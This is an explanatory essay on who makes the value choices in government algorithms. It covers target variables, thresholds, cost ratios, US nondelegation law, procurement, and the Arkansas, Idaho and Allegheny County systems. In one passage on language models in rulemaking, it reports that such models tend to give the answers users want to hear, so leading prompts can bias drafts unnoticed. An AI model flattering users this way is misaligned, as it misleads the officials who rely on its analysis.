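# Human control over value choices in automated regulation: who sets the parameters, inputs and shutdown authority for government algorithms

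## Where are the value choices in a government algorithm?

Automated regulation is the use of software by a public body to make, apply or enforce rules, with or without an official approving each result. Much of it is old and routine. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017), a study of machine learning under American administrative law, describes a model that the Internal Revenue Service began developing in 2001 to rank tax debts by the risk of nonpayment, and a system Chicago uses to choose which restaurants to inspect. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to choose which claims to investigate for universal credit, a benefit for people on low incomes.

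People disagree about what counts as a government algorithm. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes how New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, whose members spent months unable to agree on whether a spreadsheet counted. There is a case for including spreadsheets, because an official can use one to cut off someone's income just as they could with the newest AI model.

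All these systems contain value choices, which are decisions about goals, trade-offs or tolerable errors that data alone cannot settle. An agency may learn from its records that a tenth of claims contain a mistake, but not how many honest families it may leave without money to catch one of those mistakes.

### One claim, from input to action

Suppose a ministry pays a monthly child allowance and wants software to stop payments that should not go out. A mother works extra shifts in March and reports her earnings on the ministry's online form. Her answers and the tax records the ministry's computer fetches are the input, meaning the data a system receives about a case or situation. Someone has already decided what the form asks. If it has no box for irregular earnings, a month of overtime looks the same as a permanent raise.

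The software uses the input to compute p, the probability that the payment is improper. But "improper" has to be represented by something measurable, called the target variable. The ministry might use past cases in which an auditor demanded money back. That would put clerical slips in the same class as deliberate fraud and leave out every family that received too little.

Santa Clara County, California, faced a choice of this kind with a tool that uses data from seven county agencies to decide which homeless people should get permanent housing first. Its target variable is whether a person will become a heavy user of costly public services in the next year. Levy and colleagues say this choice may be justifiable, since high cost may go with high need and savings may pay for more help. They also point out that a young person who costs little now may suffer more over a lifetime, and that women,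 immigrants and minorities may cost less for reasons unrelated to need. If nobody settles such questions beforehand, the people who build the model do so when they choose its target variable.

The objective function is the quantity a system's builders set it to maximise or minimise. Coglianese and Lehr explain that for software that reads handwritten digits on envelopes, this quantity is accuracy, or how often the program identifies a digit correctly. That works well enough for the post, because one misread digit does about as much harm as another. But accuracy is a poor objective for a ministry that decides benefit claims, because it gives the same weight to leaving a family without rent money as to making a small overpayment.

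Some systems calculate a score by adding up points. A weight is a factor's share of that score. For example, a mismatch with tax records might make up 60 per cent of the total and a recent change of address 10 per cent. A threshold is the score at which a system's output triggers an action. Weights and thresholds are both parameters, or adjustable settings that affect results. People choose these settings, whereas the computer works out learned parameters from data, often in enormous numbers.

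Someone also chose what the ministry does in cases above the threshold. It could stop the money at once, or keep paying and ask for a payslip. In a false alarm, the mother loses her rent money if the payments stop, but has only an hour of paperwork if they continue.

Officials working without software never write down many of their value choices. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, revives political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that administrators cannot rank values in the abstract and that they find out what they prefer only by choosing between concrete policies. Algorithmic decision-making, as its builders usually conceive it, requires values to be ranked first, which Narayanan considers a grave weakness. But Levy and colleagues note that spelling out a vague policy gives lawyers and campaigners something definite to argue with, provided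 they get to see it.

### Supporting a decision and determining it

A caseworker at the ministry might see the mother's score and decide for herself whether to stop the payments, or the payment system might stop them without human review. Coglianese and Lehr call the first use of the score supportive and the second determinative. They regard supportive uses as legally unremarkable, like an official's use of any other research.

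The line between supportive and determinative systems is less firm in practice. Britain's Home Office used a tool that gave visa applications a risk rating, and Sales reports that the ratings significantly affected the outcomes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can make a supportive system determinative without any change to its code. Heavy caseloads and tight deadlines can have the same effect.

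Government algorithms also differ in whether they rule on a particular person or firm, which lawyers call adjudication, or make general rules, which lawyers call rulemaking. For adjudication, Coglianese and Lehr imagine a system at the US agency that oversees pipeline safety. It would search hundreds of variables, from live sensor readings to the operators' tax returns, for signs of imminent failure. When the forecast risk was high enough, it would send an order that shut off a section of pipe, without human intervention. This would be adjudication because the order would bind one operator at one place. The value choice is how much predicted danger justifies cutting off the gas to a town in January.

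Coglianese and Lehr's example of rulemaking is a real system in Los Angeles. Street sensors continuously feed data to a machine-learning system that sets the traffic signals to improve traffic flow. Coglianese and Lehr count this as rulemaking because a signal fixes the rule for anyone driving down that street at that moment. No official decides when a given light turns red, and none can really explain why it did. But people chose the goal, and "flow" can be defined in different ways. It could mean vehicles per hour, which counts a full bus the same as a car with one person in it. It could also mean passengers per hour, or include the time pedestrians spend at the kerb.

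A forecast is not enough to justify a more consequential rule, because the case for a rule depends on what it would cause, and machine learning finds patterns without establishing causes. Coglianese and Lehr therefore sketch a simulation for the US workplace-safety regulator. Simulated employers, each perhaps trying to maximise profit, respond to several draft regulations, and the program selects the draft whose predicted effects score best on the regulator's objective function. People would still have to make assumptions about what employers want, define what counts as a good effect, and write the drafts, and the program could not select a stricter rule unless someone had drafted it.

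### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of system follows fixed rules that people wrote out in full. Sales gives the simple example of a computerised decision tree, which guides a decision in stages, such as whether the claimant lives in the country, whether there are children under 16 and whether earnings exceed the limit. The value choices are in the cut-offs and exceptions, which anyone with access to the rules can read. People may still blame the algorithm. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of front-line workers, staff faulted a "very complex algorithm", but Levy and colleagues observe that it had applied exactly the rules that decision-makers gave it.

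A learned model works differently because nobody writes the rule that leads from input to output. Levy and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse: the training algorithm, which learns from past cases, and the learned model it produces, which handles new ones. During training, the computer goes through the data repeatedly and adjusts its predictions to do better on the objective function. In older statistical work, an analyst chose the variables and wrote the equation that joined them. With machine learning, the analyst no longer does this and so loses an easy way to explain why a particular claim scored high.

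People make their choices outside the learned model itself, by deciding which past cases it learns from, which inputs it receives, what it predicts, what counts as success, and where the threshold goes. The past cases deserve particular suspicion. If a ministry's auditors spent ten years checking mainly single parents, its records will contain many errors by single parents and few by anyone else. Coglianese and Lehr defend such systems on legal grounds largely because people must still specify them.

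Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text that is statistically likely given the vast body of human writing they learned from. Officials steer them with written instructions, called prompts. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, observes that these models "generally do as they are told". A standing instruction, the system prompt, can apply to every exchange, and each member of staff then types a request on top of it. "List the weakest rules in this chapter" and "list the costs and benefits of each rule in this chapter" would use the same model on the same chapter for different purposes.

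Instructions control a model's output less precisely than weights do. Ascher warns that the models tend to produce answers that users want to hear, so a leading question can bias an answer without the official noticing. The same question may also get different answers on different days, partly by chance. Part of Ascher's remedy is to give whoever reviews a draft the prompts that produced it. The reviewer still would not see everything that shaped the draft, because the developer's design also affects what a model will write.

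Some important value choices cannot be found by inspecting a system's settings or software. ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations. According to meeting notes ProPublica obtained, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." That is a decision about how much error to tolerate.

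Agencies can also chain the three kinds together. At the invented ministry, a language model might summarise the mother's letter, a learned model might score her claim, and a fixed rule might stop the payment.

### One model, two policies

A threshold shows a value choice in its barest form, because it is a single number. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly stopping a payment (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing an improper one (a false negative). If the ministry stops a claim whose probability of being improper is p, it runs a chance of 1 − p of having wronged someone, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it pays, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Stopping is the cheaper course when

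p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version of this rule and stressed that the costs need not be money. They can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) treats the cost ratio as an exchange rate. Rating one error four times as costly as another means accepting four of the less costly errors in place of one of the more costly. Outside welfare, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to the routing of donated kidneys.

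If the ministry thinks the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If it thinks a wrongful stop nine times as bad as a missed improper payment, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

Suppose the model scores 10,000 claims, also invented. It gives 9,000 of them a p of 0.02, 700 a p of 0.60, and 300 a p of 0.95. If those probabilities are right, the three groups contain 180, 420 and 285 improper payments.

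| Threshold | Payments stopped | Stopped wrongly | Improper payments missed | Total cost at 1 to 1 | Total cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 295 | 180 | 475 | 2,835 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 15 | 600 | 615 | 735 |

Both rows use the same model, and their policies differ only on the 700 claims in the middle. Stopping those claims catches 420 improper payments and deprives 280 families of money they are owed. Stopping them does more harm than good if a wrongful stop is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed improper payment, because 420 is one and a half times 280. A more accurate model might separate some of the proper claims from the improper ones and shrink the problem, but as long as the model makes errors, the ministry has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

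The threshold of 0.5 also produces fewer mistakes in total, 475 compared with 615. A ministry that asked its engineers only for the most accurate system would therefore get a threshold of 0.5 and 280 more wrongful stops, without anyone having compared the harms of the two kinds of error. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and so use 0.5 implicitly. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this threshold a convention that is well motivated only if the two errors do equal harm and the model is correctly specified.

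The formula requires a large, representative data set and a calibrated model, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. Calibrated means that about sixty of every hundred claims scored at 0.60 really are improper. The short formula also gives no credit for correct decisions, but *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) sets out a fuller one that does. If each error counts as a loss of 1, paying an entitled family on time counts as a gain of 2, and stopping an improper payment earns no credit, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Elkan also warns that all these figures must start from the same baseline, or the ministry will count the same harm twice.

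A single threshold also treats every family's loss as equal. A missed payment may only inconvenience a household with savings but lead to eviction for one without. The ministry could vary the estimated loss from case to case, as Elkan does for credit card fraud, where the loss depends on the size of the transaction. Declining to do so in order to treat everyone alike would also be a value choice.

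Often no one compares the harm of a wrongful stop with that of a missed improper payment. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) distinguishes thresholds based on a model's predictive performance from thresholds that match the staff available. If the ministry can review only 300 stopped claims a month, it will set the threshold somewhere between 0.60 and 0.95. Its staffing limits will then lead it to act as though a wrongful stop were between 1.5 and 19 times as bad as a missed improper payment. Narayanan objects to treating such limits as given, because money for a better model could go to wider access instead.

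Evidence can help with the ratio. Narayanan cites work on jailing people before trial by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The respondents rated even short spells in jail as a grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could pick out people dangerous enough to justify detention. Such a survey informs the choice, but someone still has to decide whether survey answers should count and whose answers to use.

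### Setting, overriding, shutting down

Control over such a system takes three forms, which different people may hold. One is setting the system, which means choosing its target, weights, thresholds, inputs and instructions. Whoever does this decides for all 10,000 families at once, usually before any of them has applied.

An official overrides the system by replacing its result in a single case. A caseworker who knows that the mother's overtime ended in March can release her payment despite the score. The override doesn't change the threshold, so the next parent with a month of overtime loses the allowance unless another caseworker notices.

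Shutdown means stopping the system for all cases, temporarily or permanently. This ends the wrongful stopping of payments, but the allowance is still due on the first of the month. The ministry therefore needs a fallback of staff, procedures and records to do the work without the system.

Each of these powers comes from delegation, in which a legislature transfers decision power to an agency, or an agency transfers it to staff, firms or machines. At the ministry, a contractor might set the threshold, a caseworker might override it, and only the minister might be able to switch the system off. The caseworker could correct many cases without knowing the threshold.

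## Does the law count choosing the goal and keeping an off switch as control?

At the invented ministry, a contractor could set the threshold while only the minister could switch the software off. American federal law would probably count this as government control, as long as an official had approved the threshold, because its rules on delegating power require little.

Those rules start from the US Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give that power away, but it may let agencies work out the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest" as a sufficient principle.

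Judges developed the doctrine on the assumption that power would be delegated to people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, wrote about "cyberdelegation", or relying on computer programs to make government decisions, in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks*. Coglianese and Lehr argued in 2017 that the Constitution allows this.

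### The argument that people stay in control

Coglianese and Lehr note that people, not the algorithm, set the objective function, so they call an algorithm autonomous only in the sense that it can run continuously and turn its outputs into action without further help.

They then argue that an objective function can serve as an intelligible principle. Such a principle guides an agency towards a goal, and an objective function is a goal written as mathematics. If "the public interest" is clear enough for a court, they reason, a precise and measurable goal must be too. They also expect that a Congress that knowingly authorised machine learning would see the need to say what the machines should optimise.

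Delegation to private firms is a more awkward comparison. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made wage and hour agreements between the largest coal producers and the miners binding on other producers. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", and a machine might seem even further from government than a coal company. Coglianese and Lehr answer that the coal law was objectionable because big producers could serve their own interests by writing rules that hurt smaller rivals. Software has no business interests of its own and optimises whatever the people deploying it specify, so this concern disappears as long as those people are authorised officials.

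Courts also let private bodies help regulate when an agency makes the final decision. Four years after *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. According to Coglianese and Lehr, officials have at least that much power over an algorithm. They can reject the rule it selects, change its settings or "pull the plug", and if a rule needs an official's signature, a person decides whether it takes effect.

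Finally, they compare algorithms to measuring instruments. *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004) concerned limits on how many radio stations one owner could hold in a local market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on Arbitron, a private company, to measure the stations' audiences. A federal appeals court found no improper delegation, because Arbitron only supplied a way of measuring concentration and the FCC alone decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency does much the same as the FCC did when it gives a program a list of possible rules and an objective function, even if the program immediately issues the rule it selects. They liken this to officials using a thermometer to work out how cold to keep fish.

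More often, Congress gives power to "the Secretary," who then decides to use software. Coglianese and Lehr see no general bar to that either, because Secretaries already rely on aides whose work they can endorse or override.

Coglianese and Lehr imagine financial regulators using an automated system to adjust the rules of electronic trading in real time, and they accept that no official could check each change before it took effect. Officials could still disable or modify the system afterwards, but Coglianese and Lehr allow that it may sometimes be reasonable to demand more than that.

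Coglianese and Lehr make another concession in a footnote. David Barron and Elena Kagan had proposed that courts defer more to legal interpretations that an agency's leaders personally adopt than to those of junior staff. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that, under this approach, a system should perhaps receive additional scrutiny when only low-level staff choose its objective and make its other value choices. This is a significant concession because their whole argument depends on the right people having made those choices.

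### A precise goal may not be a limit

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) doubt that an arbitrary goal for a system to maximise bears "the slightest resemblance" to an intelligible principle addressed to officials. They say little more about this, but the case law gives their view some support.

The principle has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that when a statute delegates power without standards, the agency cannot fix the defect by adopting its own limits. An objective function written by an agency's engineers is therefore not enough, because it shows only that the agency had a goal. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is stronger where Congress itself states the objective, but they acknowledge that legislators have not drafted statutes with algorithms in mind.

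A law can also constrain an agency without setting a number, as the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) illustrates. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical cap or rate for the contributions that telecommunications companies make to a fund subsidising service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, observing that a law with a numerical limit can still leave an agency with boundless power, while a law without numbers can constrain it tightly. The statute tells the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" for the programmes, which means no less and no more than they need.

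An objective function can fail in the same way as a numerical limit. "Minimise the number of improper payments" is precise enough to program, but the ministry could achieve it perfectly by paying nobody. The justices asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. An objective function can express a policy, but someone has to add boundaries, such as a ceiling on how many entitled families may lose their payments.

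Even so, Coglianese and Lehr are probably right about what courts would do. The Harvard Law Review's note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the 2025 telecommunications case, calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and says the Supreme Court has used it to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935. The Court also declined to hear a refrigerants company's case that offered a chance to change or replace the intelligible-principle test, as Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reported. An analysis of the telecommunications ruling on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, suggests that the Court has already addressed its worries about excessive delegation in two other ways. It requires agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance (the major questions doctrine), and it has ended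 judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law.

### What a thermometer leaves out

A thermometer measures a fish's temperature, which does not depend on what anyone wants from the fish. Inspectors can check the reading against another thermometer, and a separate rule sets how cold the fish must be. Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that an official who fines a food company need only show that the thermometer reads accurately, not explain how it works. An agency could validate an algorithm in a similar way, by running it on randomly selected cases that officials also decide and asking experts to examine the disagreements.

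This works for predictions, since auditors can check whether the ministry's model is calibrated. An objective function is different because it also sets how much of one good to give up for another.

Take the workplace-safety simulation that Coglianese and Lehr imagine, with invented figures. Draft A would prevent 100 injuries a year and cost $20 million. Draft B would prevent 160 and cost $50 million. Let v be the value, in millions of dollars, that the agency puts on preventing one injury. The drafts then score:

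A = 100v − 20

B = 160v − 50

Draft B wins if 60v is greater than 30, which means that preventing an injury is worth more than $500,000. At $400,000 the program selects A, by 20 to 14. At $600,000 it selects B, by 46 to 40. The simulation may predict injuries and costs perfectly in both cases, and inspecting workplaces will not show which value of v is correct. Two sound simulations can therefore produce different laws if they use different values of v.

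If Coglianese and Lehr reply that a person chose v, their case depends entirely on who chose it and with what authority, and the comparison with instruments adds nothing. The Arbitron ruling is consistent with this, since the FCC had kept the judgment about the public interest for itself. In a footnote on due process, Coglianese and Lehr themselves point out that an agency could bias an algorithm through its preferred ratio of false positives to false negatives, a setting that a thermometer doesn't have.

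### Who answers for the decision?

Cuéllar worried about losing the arguments through which officials work out what they want. People may agree that food should be safe at a reasonable cost and still disagree about how to achieve it. Saying that economic sanctions should change another country's behaviour is easy, but choosing the sanctions involves political trade-offs. Software would make those trade-offs implicitly, through its method of analysis. Cuéllar also feared that responsibility would be spread between an agency's leaders and the software's designers, leaving decisions that nobody involved could explain.

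Idaho's health agency built a tool to allocate hours of home care to disabled people. Calo and Citron recount that the American Civil Liberties Union sued and questioned the agency's employees under oath about who had built what. Each employee said someone else was responsible. The plaintiffs' lawyer said "everybody was pointing around in a circle." The court found that more than 18 per cent of the records used to build the tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information.

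Coglianese replies that automation can make government more accountable. A national programme depends on thousands of officials, some of whom will shirk or follow their own preferences, whereas a computer program applies the same objective in every case. He cites a study of one Social Security office in which the share of disability claims granted by the fifteen most active judges ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Unless the judges' caseloads were very different, a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge got the file.

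Software could narrow that range, but it could also apply one badly chosen trade-off to every claimant. Consistency therefore does not resolve Cuéllar's worry about who considered the trade-off.

Cuéllar did not think existing agencies were models of public debate. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) traces the difficulty to 1887, long before computers. Complex technology calls for expert agencies, but their expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to understand and oversee. In response, the law required records, reasons and openness, and Caputo argues that these requirements piled up until government became less comprehensible and less effective.

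Cuéllar's remedies would make particular officials answerable. Courts generally presume that an official who followed the required procedure decided properly, and they do not ask how the official reached the decision. In The Regulatory Review's *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, he suggests adjusting that presumption to require that officials clearly recognised the risks of relying on systems too complex for them to understand. He would also have courts compare an agency's stated reasons with the analysis it actually used. For example, an agency might justify freezing an organisation's assets by citing a statutory threshold of suspicion, while its algorithm kept redefining that threshold as new data arrived. Such inquiries could show whether an authorised official chose the objective, as Coglianese and Lehr assume.

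### Agencies without expertise

Calo and Citron mainly object that Coglianese and Lehr confuse the legal test with the reasons behind it. Courts let Congress give agencies broad powers because a few hundred legislators cannot master railways, disease control and nuclear energy. Agencies can gather experts, who use their discretion and adapt when circumstances change. An agency that passes its decisions to software it does not understand gives up the expertise, discretion and ability to adapt that justified its power, and Calo and Citron remark that Congress could then hire the software vendor itself.

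Their leading example is Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses there interviewed disabled people and filled out a 286-question survey to decide how many hours of home care each should receive. The state then replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm, which treated an amputee as having no foot problems. The residents who sued had lost an average of 43 per cent of their care. Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. During the trial, the algorithm's author checked one plaintiff's case by hand and found a mistake that nobody at the agency had caught. The agency had the authority to reject the mistaken result, but this was of little use because its officials could not tell that the result was wrong.

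Calo and Citron acknowledge that the cases that reach court may be the worst ones, but there may also be many more like them. Most of their examples come from the states, and they assume that the justification for federal agencies also applies to state agencies. They accept that officials could become expert in their systems and build them to preserve discretion, but they are sceptical after two decades of evidence.

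Coglianese argues that a good system adds expertise. He says the Veterans Administration adopted its model for predicting which veterans are at high risk of suicide because the model outperformed experienced psychiatrists. That is a fair answer to the claim that automation always discards expertise, but it is less help with Arkansas, where the agency could not explain its system or find the errors in it. The nondelegation test does not distinguish between the two cases because it does not cover how well an agency understands its tools.

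Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, replies to the critics more generally. He expects a success story for every horror story and complains that scholars keep citing the same worst cases. He points out that the law has never demanded anything close to full transparency and that American courts deliberately leave many enforcement decisions unreviewed. He therefore expects lawyers to fight most disputes over government algorithms under existing law. This supports Coglianese and Lehr's account of what the law requires, whereas Calo and Citron are asking whether those requirements should be enough.

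Coglianese concedes that an automated government might lack empathy, even if it were more accurate and accountable. He proposes a right to human empathy, with officials available to listen and help when the stakes are high. He would not give people a right to a human decision, because that would also preserve human errors and prejudices.

### Judgment moves upstream

Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, agree that someone always exercises judgment about goals, data and competing values, but add that "she may simply not be visible." Automation moves this judgment to an earlier stage. If an agency used a learning system to select refugees for resettlement, engineers would make many of the important choices before any particular family applied, probably with little or no direct understanding of what refugees go through. The engineers' blind spots would become part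 of the law, and the families might never learn of them.

Cuéllar and Huq also see an advantage in making choices early. To write a cost function, an objective function that penalises wrong predictions, someone has to say exactly what the regulation is for and which errors matter most. This gives the agency a chance to show the public how it makes trade-offs, but the benefit depends on the agency publishing these choices. An agency that changes the function later may have to consult the public first.

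A legislature might even write the learning system into the statute. Cuéllar and Huq imagine a pollution standard that adjusts as factories and their customers change their behaviour. Legislators could then fix the goal directly instead of trusting an agency that may be too close to the industry. But they would have to trust the programmers and the suppliers of training data, who could also distort the goal. Cuéllar and Huq suggest that legislators demand benchmarks, as well as explanations of the design that help with practical decisions instead of giving only technical detail.

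A law that keeps updating itself could also outlast the majority that passed it. Later legislatures can now influence an agency by changing its budget or putting pressure on its leaders, but they would have less influence over a system that followed its original objective. Cuéllar and Huq see some merit in this, since voters are most attentive when a legislature passes a law, but warn that it may strengthen "the dead hand of the past" against legislators with a current mandate.

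Those legislators could repeal the law, but repeal may be harder than enactment. *Delegation Running Ratchet* (Diedrich, 2026) discusses a problem that two Supreme Court justices raised during argument over President Trump's tariffs. Congress needs only a bare majority to give power to the President, but probably needs a supermajority to take it back, because the President can veto the attempt. A President who liked what a learning system was doing could likewise veto a repeal that would switch it off.

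### Approval before and after

When Coglianese and Lehr wrote in 2017, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. They found it hard to see a court applying that doctrine and rejecting an agency's decision to use machine learning, though they warned that the doctrine might change. The Supreme Court abolished it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves whether a statute that gives a power to "the Secretary" lets the Secretary automate that power.

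Courts may still say yes, because the comparison with aides does not depend on *Chevron* deference. Barron and Kagan's proposal does, since it was about which officials' interpretations should receive that deference. A court that wanted to examine objectives chosen by junior staff more closely would now need another legal basis.

The other half of the telecommunications case is the important ruling for private contractors. The FCC has a private non-profit estimate the fund's expenses and the revenues of the companies that pay into it. Dividing expenses by revenues gives the share of revenue each company must contribute, which was 25.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2022. The FCC appoints the non-profit's board and approves its budget. It reviews the estimates and can revise them before it publishes the percentage. The FCC then has 14 days to make further changes before the figure counts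 as approved.

The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Supreme Court thought it was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given." This rule is very favourable to agencies that buy software, because an official who approves a vendor's recommended threshold can satisfy the test without understanding the number.

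But that approval comes before anyone has to pay, and courts disagree about whether control after the fact is enough. Congress has authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. It can investigate, fine and sue people without first asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the FTC can later reverse its penalties. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this "tail-end" review left the Authority in charge. Penalties normally take effect as soon as the Authority decides, and the accused may settle before any review.

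The Sixth Circuit upheld the scheme, at least against a challenge to the law as a whole. It reasoned that penalties were subject to review and that the FTC could tighten its control by making rules, including one requiring the Authority to ask permission first. Petitions for the Supreme Court to hear both cases were pending in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Neither case concerned software, and courts might treat a system that an agency runs itself differently from a private corporation. But Coglianese and Lehr rely on rulings about private bodies to show that ultimate control is enough, so the courts' disagreement matters for the fast systems in their concession, where officials can intervene only after the software has acted. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, an unused power to restrain such a system would count as control, while the Fifth Circuit would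 give it much less weight. Neither court's test covers whether the agency could manage without the system.

### A stricter rule

American states can be stricter than the federal government about delegation. I-CONnect's *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective* explains that federal doctrine increasingly treats legislative power as a power to authorise others, while state doctrine, at its most serious, treats it as a responsibility. So Coglianese and Lehr's argument about federal law may not apply to state systems like those in Arkansas and Idaho.

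Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets a machine issue an official decision in an individual case without human involvement only if legislation permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or evaluative judgment. If a statute allowed it, a ministry could use software to grant a fixed allowance to everyone who meets fixed conditions, but it could not let software alone decide whether a family's hardship justified an exception, even if the minister could easily switch the software off. The rule applies only to fully automated decisions, so the ministry could avoid it by having an official approve each result.

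## Who chooses the target, the weights and the thresholds in practice?

When an official approves an automated system's result, other people have usually already chosen what the system predicts, what data it uses and where the threshold goes. Often those people work for a contractor.

Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes, when sentencing offenders. One of them, Eric Loomis, challenged its use, partly because of how it might treat gender. The state replied that the software compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. But in 2017 the federal government's lawyer urged the US Supreme Court not to take the case because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender." Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, found no sign that Wisconsin had deliberated about how to account for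 gender, and concluded that the state had left the question to the vendor.

### Buying a policy

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that this happens because agencies treat a policy decision as a purchase. American procurement rules aim at good prices, fair bidding, innovation and competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. Federal law makes agencies publish draft rules and consider comments, but exempts contracts and internal management. An agency that puts a value choice into a binding regulation must normally explain and defend it in public. But the agency can buy software that makes the same choice without having to explain or defend it, and the vendor's default then becomes public policy.

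Mulligan and Bamberger find that five design choices involve policy: what the system optimises, its target variable, the type of model, the training data and the way staff interact with it. Agencies typically have no say in these choices, or in whether the software favours false positives or false negatives. Levy and colleagues point out that local governments still welcome software sold as a way to do more with less, because their income from other levels of government has shrunk for decades as a share of revenue and many states limit what they can raise themselves.

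For a 2018 study that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed open-records requests about six programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm, with every factor and weight, and a detailed account of its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to address or how to measure its success, though people may have discussed these things without recording them. Most agencies' documents also showed that they had no access to the algorithm, so they could not check its weights.

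### Contestable design

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policymaking. American courts can strike down an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not base it on reasoning. Mulligan and Bamberger would apply this standard to design choices that limit an agency's later discretion or settle a question of values. To meet it, agencies would need technical experts, perhaps shared across government like the digital teams the Obama administration set up. Agencies would also carry out impact assessments and involve the public.

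The remedy also includes what Mulligan and Bamberger call contestable design. Software designed this way exposes the features and settings that involve values to the people who use and oversee it. It also prompts them to engage with its results and gives them a continuing part in its development. At the invented ministry, the caseworker's screen might show that the mother's claim scored 0.60, that the threshold was 0.5, and that the finance director chose 0.5 because she considered the two kinds of error equally bad. The director's own screen might show that raising the threshold to 0.9 would spare 280 entitled families but let through 420 more improper payments.

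People who can see a setting can't necessarily change it. The caseworker might think the threshold indefensible and still have to apply it. Contestable design therefore also needs a legal rule that obliges someone to answer her objection.

Mulligan and Bamberger's later article, *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2025), extends the remedy from the purchase of a system to its whole life. They would leave authority with the agencies that know each field instead of creating a central AI regulator, and give those agencies shared methods for assessing risk. Agencies would hire experts directly, judge systems by their effects on people, and involve those people throughout design and use. Designers would keep values adjustable wherever possible. The article also warns against relying on risk assessment alone, because an agency can measure risks carefully without deciding which values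 are at risk.

Its examples are initiatives of the Biden administration, in which Mulligan was a senior technology official in 2023 and 2024, so it is partly a participant's account. The initiatives are good evidence of what a government can ask its agencies to do, but that doesn't establish whether they changed who set any particular threshold.

### Who decided what in Allegheny County

The Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which calls about possible child neglect to investigate. Outsiders can trace the county's choices unusually well because it answered the records request, and it probably made those choices more carefully than most. According to the DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county invited bids in 2014 and then chose a university team led by Rhema Vaithianathan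 of Auckland University of Technology. Staff began using the tool in August 2016.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which allegations the county must always investigate | Pennsylvania's legislature, which included abuse and severe neglect |
| What the tool predicts | The research team and the county together |
| Whether race could be an input | The county, after an ethics review and discussions with community representatives |
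| Which other variables to keep | The research team |
| Where mandatory investigation begins | The county |
| Whether to investigate a particular family | A call screener recommends and a supervisor decides |

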